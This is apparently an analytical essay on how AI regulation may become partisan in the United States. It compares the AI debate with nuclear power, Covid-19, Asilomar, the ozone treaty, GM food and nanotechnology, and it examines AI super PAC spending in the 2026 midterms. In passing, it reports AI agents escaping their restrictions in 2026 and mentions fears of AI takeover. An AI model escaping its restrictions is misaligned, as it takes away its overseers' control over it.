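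*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, examined American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards. It identified several competing frames, or ways of explaining what the issue was about. In the "progress" frame, nuclear power was essential to economic growth and its critics were afraid of change. In the "public accountability" frame, companies put profit before safety and hid the dangers. In the "runaway" frame, people had released a force they could no longer control.

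The progress frame had almost no competition until the 1970s. In October 1966, part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the national press paid little attention. By March 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, environmental and consumer groups had spent years arguing that reactors were dangerous and their owners untrustworthy. That accident dominated the news for days. It released little radiation, but about 140,000 people temporarily left the area.

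Public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after Three Mile Island, and to 34% in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, according to CBS News polls. The accidents were surely part of the reason. Gamson and Modigliani thought the media and the public influenced each other, and that people also drew on their own experience and conversations with friends. They did not claim that the frames alone changed people's minds.

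The parties took opposing positions on nuclear power within about 16 months of the Three Mile Island accident. In their 1980 platform, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as safer energy sources became available, while Republicans wanted to build more. The Democratic position was a compromise between environmental groups, which wanted the plants closed, and President Jimmy Carter and the construction unions. Carter, who had trained as a nuclear engineer in the navy, still saw a role for reactors, and the unions wanted the work.

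The conflict over nuclear power lost urgency because utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. Construction costs had risen sharply, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected. Concern about climate change then gave Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear power, since reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while running. In 2020 the party's platform supported it for the first time since 1972. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which aimed to speed up the licensing of new reactors, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House.

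Voters in both parties also became more favourable to nuclear power, though the gap between them stayed about the same. Pew found that 53% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats wanted more nuclear plants in 2020, compared with 69% and 52% in 2025. With majorities in both parties now in favour, leaders of either party could support new plants without defying most of their own voters.

The competing stories about AI are much like those about nuclear power. Andreessen's account is close to the progress frame, Gebru's to public accountability and Yudkowsky's to runaway technology. When AI agents escaped their restrictions in 2026, people already had explanations for what had happened, as they did after the accident at Three Mile Island but not after the one at the Fermi reactor. An accident is more likely to change opinion when critics have already explained what one would mean.

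Nuclear power became less divisive partly because utilities stopped building plants, so politicians could mostly avoid the subject for decades. AI companies, by contrast, are expanding quickly, and more voters use their products or live near their data centres every year, so the parties will have to keep deciding what to do about the industry.

### Covid-19: a split within weeks

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, was among the first American politicians to raise the alarm about Covid-19. He was warning about the outbreak in China in January 2020, and Trump restricted travel from China at the end of that month. On 25 February a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, told Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities. Three days later Trump told a rally that Democrats were politicising the virus and that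 "this is their new hoax". He later said that "hoax" referred to their criticism of him, not to the disease.

Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and soon afterwards asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between 20 and 23 March. In *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), they reported that Republicans were already less worried than Democrats, less likely to follow the CDC's advice on matters such as washing hands and avoiding contact with other people, and more supportive of closing borders. Party predicted behaviour and opinions more consistently than any other factor in the survey.

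The parties in Congress were still cooperating. On 25 March the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. Politicians in both parties wanted to send money to voters and businesses, but their agreement did not lead Republican and Democratic voters to behave alike.

Some of the early gap probably arose because Democrats faced more danger, as the virus hit New York and other large, Democratic cities first. But that doesn't explain why Republicans wanted tighter borders while worrying less about the disease. Many Republicans had also spent the previous month hearing from Trump, whom they trusted, that the virus was under control.

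The parties also reacted differently to the measures against Covid-19. Governors closed shops, schools and churches, and many Republicans objected to the use of government power and to the cost for small businesses. By mid-April Trump was encouraging protests against Democratic governors' restrictions. After he said he would not wear a mask, whether a person wore one became a sign of party loyalty.

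But the gap in mask-wearing narrowed over the summer of 2020. In June, Pew found that 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time during the previous month. By August the figures were 92% and 76%. Many states and shops had begun to require masks by then, which may have led people to wear them even if they disliked the rules.

Trump's support for Covid-19 vaccines didn't undo the suspicion of public health advice that his earlier cues had helped to create among his supporters. His administration had paid for the vaccines' rapid development, and he wanted the credit. But when he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. By that September, 58% of Republicans had received a dose, compared with 90% of Democrats, according to the health research organisation KFF.

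Experience of the disease did not bring the parties back together either. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) studied the deaths of registered voters in Ohio and Florida. After all adults could get a vaccine, the rate of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The records did not include each person's vaccination status, so the study can't prove that refusing vaccines caused the difference. Still, it is a reason for caution about the hope that a serious AI accident would unite the country, since an accident would also give each party someone to blame.

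Covid-19 and AI both became public issues when party loyalties were already strong. In the 1990s many voters paid little attention to their party's position on global warming. By 2020 they were used to using a president's opinion to tell which side they were on, so a new issue could divide them quickly. AI divided liberals from conservatives in about three years, much closer to the speed of Covid-19 than to that of climate change.

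Individuals had to do far more during the pandemic, however, than they would under most rules on catastrophic AI risk, which would apply to a few companies. Everyone had to decide whether to wear a mask or visit their parents, and neighbours could see what they chose. Voters can't show loyalty to a party by testing a model for dangerous abilities, so opinions on AI safety have fewer chances to become habits. Refusing to use chatbots could become a similar sign of loyalty, but it would reflect people's opinions of the products more than their views on the risk of extinction.

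### Changing sides on AI companies

Politicians' treatment of technology companies is a useful test of whether these divisions last. Many Democrats were friendly with Silicon Valley during Obama's presidency, and Google's Eric Schmidt advised his 2012 campaign. After 2016, Democrats increasingly blamed social media companies for spreading misinformation. Republicans accused the same companies of censoring conservatives, particularly after Facebook and Twitter banned Trump in January 2021.

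Republican leaders then changed course. In 2024 Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, with life in prison if he interfered in the election. In January 2025 Zuckerberg had a prominent seat at Trump's inauguration, along with the heads of Google and Amazon, and the next day Trump announced a huge data centre project with OpenAI's Sam Altman. JD Vance had called for breaking up Google in February 2024. A year later, as vice president, he gave his Paris speech against heavy regulation of AI.

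Some Democrats changed their positions too. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same kind of danger. The differences between the bills explain much of why he signed the second, but by 2026 Democrats in Washington were also talking about AI companies far more harshly than Kamala Harris had in her 2024 campaign.

Voters at least partly followed, since within two years OpenAI became noticeably more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. By contrast, the share of Republicans who believed that global warming had begun was almost the same in 2010 and 2026. Opinions of a company can change when its chief executive befriends or quarrels with a president, so the present divide over particular AI companies may not last.

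Disagreement over government regulation is older and has been steadier. State legislators were already divided over it in 2021, before most people had heard of OpenAI. But local Republican officials became more supportive of regulation in 2023, so even this division can change.

AI could also become more lastingly partisan if it becomes an environmental issue. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental effects of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about climate change, according to UPI (2026). Most Democrats were very worried about data centres, but no more than 38% of Republicans were very worried about any of the environmental problems in the poll. People in either party can object to a data centre because it will raise their electricity bills or use their town's water. If they argue mainly about carbon emissions,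 fewer Republicans will probably support them.

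## Why some technology disputes did not divide the parties

Americans have argued about several new technologies without dividing by party. In the 1970s they disagreed over whether biologists should combine genes from different species, and in the 1980s over how quickly to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Genetically modified food started a long trade dispute with Europe. Nanotechnology, which works with materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed likely to become controversial, but few people took much interest in it. Democratic and Republican leaders held fairly similar positions in all four cases, sometimes because they or the experts had set aside the hardest questions.

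### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA could make drugs such as insulin, but they might also cause a new disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object. Berg abandoned the experiment a few months later, as Cobb recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025).

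In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Like the AI pause letter of 2023, this was a voluntary request from researchers, but the biologists did stop. Stopping was easier for them because most worked in universities on public grants and had no investors or customers waiting.

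About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the likely danger of each experiment, using secure laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money.

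### What the scientists left off the agenda

Two historians of the dispute, Sheldon Krimsky in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that the scientists reached agreement by reducing a much wider question to laboratory safety.

The clearest example is biological weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said they would not deal with that subject. One working group wanted a treaty against genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. Berg proposed a vaguer statement that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment "available today". Asked why the organisers had dropped the statement on weapons, Baltimore said the decision was deliberate, because participants disagreed over whether such limits violated the freedom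 of research. Cobb takes these details from Wright's study of the tapes.

Social questions also got little attention at Asilomar. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt 2025) describes how prominent geneticists had speculated in public in the 1960s about cloning and about breeding better human beings. The Asilomar organisers excluded human genetic engineering. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

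Money was also at stake. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that one organiser of the conference knew about the application and kept quiet, because people might have thought the scientists wanted rules only so that they could get back to work and profit. The patent eventually earned about $255 million.

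The scientists' defenders hardly dispute that they narrowed the agenda; the disagreement is about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Many of the scientists returned for a reunion 25 years later, where the consensus was that the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety, according to the reunion's organiser in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

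The harm done by not discussing weapons openly at Asilomar is hard to estimate. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and some of the Soviet scientists at the meeting were hiding their links to it. A stronger statement would hardly have stopped the programme, since the Soviet government was already violating a treaty it had signed banning biological weapons. But an open discussion might have made Western scientists more suspicious. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the organisers of a 50th-anniversary meeting in 2025 put biological weapons on the agenda.

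The dispute over Asilomar's agenda is the closest historical parallel to the one over which AI harms should count. Groups that complained that the Bletchley summit ignored workers and biased software were objecting to a narrow agenda, much as Science for the People had. But the organisers at Asilomar left out a possible catastrophe as well as the social questions. They kept only the danger that scientists could reduce by changing how they worked, which was also the least likely to start a political argument.

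### The dispute in Cambridge

Their agreement didn't settle the matter for people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier permitted experiments. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. He asked why such work belonged in one of the most crowded cities in the country, and whether the bacteria would get into the sewers.

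After two hearings that summer, the city council suspended the research, at first for three months, and appointed a board of residents to assess the danger. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky. They questioned experts on both sides for five months, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's, and the council agreed. The residents thought scientists shouldn't make such decisions alone, but they too set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their task.

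Cambridge is weak evidence about the national parties, because Vellucci was a Democrat in a city with few Republicans. The quarrel was between residents and universities. Members of Congress proposed national rules in 1977 and 1978, but no bill became law. Politicians had also begun to see biotechnology as an important industry that Japan might take over if America hesitated, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

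Without a federal law, companies that took no federal money didn't have to follow the NIH rules. Local governments partly filled the gap. In 1981 Cambridge passed rules for commercial work after negotiating with Biogen, an early biotechnology company. Biogen accepted inspections and fees because it wanted certainty before spending millions on a building. The next year Vellucci privately told the head of another company, "I'm going to roast you", but said he wanted the firm in Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, but the local rules evidently didn't drive the companies out.

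Similar research caused much more conflict when people connected it to older disputes. In West Germany in the 1980s, the public discussed recombinant DNA together with cloning, embryo research and the memory of Nazi eugenics, and Brandt finds that debate far more intense than the American one. In the United States, research on stem cells from human embryos became part of the fight over abortion, and Congress repeatedly banned federal funding for it. The narrow agenda at Asilomar probably helped to limit conflict, but it also helped that the experiments used bacteria and not embryos.

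### Reagan and the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. That ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if scientists proved the gases were harmful. The government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes for other uses but stopped most of that research around 1980, because nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

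In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year DuPont endorsed worldwide limits on CFCs, which destroy ozone. It feared that the United States would otherwise act alone, which would hurt American producers and spare their European rivals. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the replacements.

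Ronald Reagan, a Republican who had promised to reduce regulation, had to choose between his own officials. Newspapers reported that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, would rather people wore hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted large cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Government economists strengthened their case by estimating that the cuts would cost tens of billions of dollars and bring trillions in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Reagan, who had recently had skin cancer, sided with those who supported a treaty.

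In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, a kind of concession the Senate rejected 95 to 0 in its 1997 climate resolution. The Senate may have accepted the concession in the ozone treaty because giving up CFCs cost far less than giving up coal and oil, and because the treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join.

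Substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were mostly unavailable in 1987, although people often credit available substitutes for this success. Companies hurried to develop them because they expected limits. Even DuPont moved slowly. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping production. Three weeks later, after a scientific review found ozone losses outside Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop.

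The original Montreal Protocol was too weak, so governments had to tighten it several times, and some of the main substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 1995 some House Republicans attacked the science and tried to delay the end of CFC production, but manufacturers had already invested in alternatives and the attempt failed. In 2022 the Senate approved cuts to those greenhouse gases by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Ozone policy had become more partisan, but far less so than climate change as a whole.

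In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development. Like DuPont, they might accept limits more readily if the limits also applied to their rivals. But DuPont could sell its customers another gas, while an AI company that agrees not to build a more powerful model has no obvious replacement for a product central to its business.

### Modified food on two continents

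American farmers began planting genetically modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. Two years later the European Union stopped approving new modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 and won in 2006. Europeans had recently been through the "mad cow disease" scandal, in which British officials wrongly assured them that beef was safe, and many did not trust regulators or American companies.

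Americans disagreed about genetically modified food, but not mainly along party lines. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. Party leaders gave them little reason to split along those lines. George H. W. Bush's administration decided in 1992 to treat most modified foods like any other food, and Bill Clinton's administration kept that policy. Both parties also had farm-state senators whose constituents grew modified crops.

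The most serious political conflict was over labels, and it was much like the later fight over state AI laws. Vermont passed a law requiring companies to label genetically modified food, and manufacturers complained that they couldn't print different packets for different states. In July 2016 Congress preempted Vermont's law with a weaker national rule, which let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers had to scan. Republican Pat Roberts of Kansas and Democrat Debbie Stabenow of Michigan wrote the Senate's compromise, and Barack Obama signed it. Critics who wanted plain labels had allies in Congress, but neither party as a whole took up their cause. When party leaders agree, people who disagree with them may have nobody effective to vote for.

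### An experiment on nanotechnology

In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested whether people would become divided over nanotechnology or come to like it as they learned about it (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). In their survey, 81% of the people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard just a little or nothing.

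The other prediction came from the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to fit their beliefs about a danger to their views on how society should work. Individualists, who want to leave people and markets alone, play down environmental dangers because taking them seriously would justify restrictions. Communitarians, who put the group's interests first, are more willing to believe that business is doing harm. The theory makes a similar distinction between hierarchs, who respect established authority, and egalitarians, who distrust commerce because they think it creates inequality.

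About 1,500 people read a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the same description plus a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible dangers, such as harmful particles in the air. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant a more favourable view.

| Group | Description only | With benefits and risks | Change |
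|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

Balanced information hardly changed how favourable the whole sample was on average, from 2.66 to 2.65, but it moved people apart by cultural outlook. Individualists began 0.08 points less favourable than communitarians and ended 0.19 points more favourable. The journal version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), became a well-known warning that facts alone don't bring people into agreement.

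The result is more modest than its reputation, since the largest of these changes is less than a fifth of a point. Kahan and colleagues used a lenient statistical test that counted only changes in the direction they expected, and even so the result for hierarchs and egalitarians fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also report that liberals and conservatives polarised, but the gap between them shrank slightly, from 0.12 points to 0.09, and they swapped places. Republicans and Democrats moved apart by 0.12 points, too little to distinguish from chance with so few people in the second group.

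### When education widens a division

If learning about a technology divides people, the best-informed citizens should be the most divided. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) tested a version of this idea in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large national survey. They compared people's opinions on six subjects with their politics, religion, education and scores on a science quiz.

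Conservatives were less likely than liberals to accept the scientific view of evolution, the Big Bang and climate change, and less willing to support stem cell research. These gaps were generally wider among people with more education. For instance, each step to the right on a seven-point political scale lowered the odds that someone accepted human evolution, and lowered them by about a further 24% among people who had studied science at both school and university.

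Political outlook made no clear difference to people's views on nanotechnology or genetically modified food, even among the more educated. The survey was large enough to rule out an effect of science education as big as the one for evolution, though only just in the case of modified food. Religious people were somewhat more doubtful about nanotechnology, but that gap did not grow with education.

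Drummond and Fischhoff suggest several reasons why education might widen a division. Educated people may be better at defending what they already believe, more confident in it, or more aware of which side their party or church has taken. The last reason, which they call speculative, best explains why education did not widen divisions over nanotechnology and genetically modified food, since the parties had not taken opposing sides for people to follow. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, and George W. Bush, a Republican, signed a law to expand it three years later.

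These findings don't contradict the experiment, because the survey didn't measure cultural outlook. Together, the survey and the experiment suggest that values can make people prone to divide, and that leaders strongly influence whether they divide by party. But the survey has weaknesses. It asked whether people would eat modified food, so it missed anyone who worried only about the environment, and the analysis of climate change used just 141 people. Its data are also old, and opinions on any of these subjects may have changed since.

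### How much seven cases can predict

The table compares these four disputes with those over climate change, nuclear power and Covid-19, and with the AI debate as it stood in late 2026. The entries are judgements, and another historian might change several of them.

| Dispute | Cost of the remedy | Industry unity | Leaders' cues | Link to existing party issues | Did the parties divide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
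| Climate change | High, across the economy | Oil and coal mostly united against limits | Opposed since the 1990s | Strong: taxes and regulation | Yes, deeply |
| Nuclear power | High for utilities and builders | Mostly united behind reactors | Opposed from 1980, closer since 2020 | Strong: environment against business | Yes, then less |
| Covid-19 | Very high, for everyone | Divided, as closures hurt some firms and helped others | Opposed within weeks | Strong: government power | Yes, quickly |
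| Recombinant DNA | Low | Little industry until about 1980 | No party positions | Weak | No |
| Ozone | Fairly low | United behind global limits from 1986 | Mostly agreed | Moderate: regulation | Hardly |
| Modified food | Low for labels, high for a ban | Seed companies and large farm groups mostly united in favour | Mostly agreed | Moderate: regulation and corporate power | Hardly |
| Nanotechnology | Few remedies proposed | Mostly united in favour | Agreed | Weak | No |
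| AI | Low for tests, high for a pause | Divided | Increasingly opposed, with factions in both parties | Strong: discrimination, speech and regulation | Partly |

Leaders' cues match the outcomes best, but that is partly circular, because a split between party leaders is part of what the table is meant to explain. The link to existing party issues also fits well, but it is much easier to judge in hindsight. In 1985 a sensible observer could have expected ozone to divide the parties, since it involved an environmental danger, a United Nations treaty and a president who disliked regulation. Industry unity predicts little by itself, since oil companies and seed companies were both fairly united, with opposite results. What an industry wants and whether it can profit from the remedy matter more.

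Seven cases are also too few to rule out coincidence. If a historian tried 20 irrelevant yes-or-no factors, each as random as a coin toss, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one perfectly separated the three divided cases from the other four. The cases aren't a random sample either, because people remember disputes with dramatic outcomes. The parties were also less sorted in 1975 and 1987 than they are now, which may explain the calm over recombinant DNA and ozone better than anything about the technologies. Weaker sorting less easily explains the calm over modified food and nanotechnology, which came later.

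Changes within a single dispute are better evidence of why some disputes divide the parties than comparisons across all seven. Biology became a party issue when it involved embryos, and DuPont changed its position when it expected limits that would also bind its rivals. Jacobson and colleagues found something similar in Colorado, where Republicans were more willing to support a strict AI rule when it didn't look like part of a long-standing partisan dispute.

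The historical cases show that a major dispute over technology need not become partisan, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the AI dispute is to become so. It already has most of the features of the disputes that did divide the parties. In September 2026, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrow bill on testing for catastrophic risks, which is the nearest thing in Congress to the Asilomar approach. The bill might attract both parties because it leaves out discrimination, jobs and surveillance, but people who care most about those harms would have good reason to object.

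## Whether taking sides helps or harms the regulation of AI

People who want AI rules disagree about whether to keep the subject out of party politics. Some prefer narrow bills, like Thune and Klobuchar's, that members of both parties can vote for. Others would rather make AI an election issue and punish politicians who side with the industry. Narrow bills may produce weak laws, and campaigning on AI may turn Republicans against rules that many of them now support.

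### The argument for staying out of party politics

Bristow and colleagues treat climate change and Covid-19 as warnings of what happens when people sort into opposing groups. They argue that sorting makes stereotypes easier to believe and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who help one group understand another because they don't fit the stereotype. For example, a religious conservative who wants to regulate AI companies can reassure other conservatives in a way that a Democratic senator can't.

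Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman, co-wrote *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), which argued that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" was holding back the regulation of AI. While the two groups attacked each other, it said, technology companies and investors were preparing to oppose practical controls of any kind. According to CSET, Arnold and Toner's research centre, the paper listed policies that both groups could support, including independent audits, incident tracking, liability and more expertise in government.

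All of them were writing about researchers and advocates, not Democrats and Republicans. Deadlock is a greater danger between parties, because most bills need the support of 60 senators and the president's signature, while researchers can't veto anything. But politicians also have to face voters, so campaigners can put pressure on them in a way they can't on researchers.

### The argument for partisan pressure

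*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), by a user of the web forum LessWrong, argued on 30 November that partisan attacks can help when the public already agrees with the attackers. For example, Donald Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's unpopular border policy didn't make him want a looser one. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read vehicle number plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him.

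A politician who takes up a popular cause looks better, garrison argues, and the cause doesn't look worse. The proposal is to fight on both sides rather than hand the issue to Democrats, so garrison also wants donors to support right-wing groups that worry about AI. Trump may be the only person who can bring about a freeze on advanced AI, but he would expect it to hurt the stock market, so getting him to act would take a great deal of political pressure.

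Caution about AI does seem to be popular in both parties. In a Politico poll, over 2,000 adults were asked to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop. Although stopping is easier to choose in a hypothetical than in a real job, a majority of both parties chose it.

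### How far tariffs and immigration resemble AI

Trump could reverse a tariff with a signature, and investors as well as Democrats were pressing him to do so. In April 2025, he paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, when investors were selling American government bonds. If he considered a freeze on AI, investors would probably press him not to impose it, as garrison expects.

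In Minneapolis, voters could watch videos of what federal agents were doing, and Trump could end the operation by withdrawing the agents. In both cases he only had to stop doing something unpopular, whereas regulating AI would require him to take new action, usually with the help of Congress, to prevent a disaster that nobody has yet seen.

The border is a closer match, because Biden did move towards his opponents. In June 2024 he restricted asylum by executive order. But four months earlier, Senate Republicans had blocked a bipartisan border bill after Trump urged them to reject it. A party that gains votes from a problem has a reason to leave it unsolved. Democrats may face the same temptation. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes them using anxiety about AI to rally voters for the next presidential election.

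The replies to Sanders came from people who chose to post them, so they can't show how many conservatives liked the cameras more because he opposed them. Climate change doesn't fit the general rule well, since Republicans grew more sceptical as Democrats took up the cause.

How much a partisan split over AI matters to people depends partly on how soon they expect a catastrophe. Someone who fears an AI takeover within three years, as Paul Christiano does, might accept a long-term split in exchange for a law in 2027. People who expect governments to be regulating AI for decades have more reason to keep Republicans willing to do it.

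### Three strategies in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 elections, rival groups tried both approaches. Most worked through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money linked to both OpenAI and Anthropic, though the two sides largely backed opposing networks.

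Leading the Future wanted one federal law to override stricter state rules. Its largest donors were Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It supported Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. Public First, funded mainly by Anthropic, wanted stronger rules but also supported candidates in both parties. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked politicians they saw as the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance drew money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together.

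Gage (2026) compared their results in *The AI factions*. The table combines that comparison with spending figures from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which both draw on official filings.

| Group | Whom it helped or attacked | Recorded spending | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Helped industry-friendly candidates in both parties | $37.6 million in 50 races | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts, won mostly in safe seats |
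| Public First | Helped supporters of AI rules in both parties | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Attacked the industry's allies, nearly all Republicans | Part of $44.4 million for all groups that wanted stronger rules, including Public First | All their targets lost |

Official records support the general account but not every figure. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs have reported raising only about $81 million. Some of the rest may belong to its affiliated non-profit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

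The spending totals differ too. Gage gives $27.9 million for the whole industry side as of 6 November, almost $10 million less than Citation Needed counts for Leading the Future alone. Late reports probably explain part of the difference. For Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, Gage gives $3.2 million, while Citation Needed's later figure is $5.2 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes $2.5 million of Graham's support to a committee that began running advertisements only in mid-October.

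Neither side is fully open about its money. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes an accusation that two of Leading the Future's super PACs hid the final recipients of over 90% of their spending by sending it through new companies with no public presence. Public First's parent non-profit doesn't have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the group for that secrecy.

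Some campaign ads funded by the AI industry appealed to loyalty to either party, using slogans that had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### Why the results don't show what the money did

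Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House in 2026 and won Senate races in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina. Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue. In a year like that, a group that attacks Republicans will look successful even if its advertisements have no effect.

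Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked 10 candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all 10 lost. Supporters can count this as 11 wins out of 11 because both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing without the groups' attacks, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). At 90% each, the figure would be about 39%. A national wave against their party would make nine losses more likely, because it would hurt all the candidates at once.

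The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, and a Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat. But one race isn't enough to show that the strategy worked.

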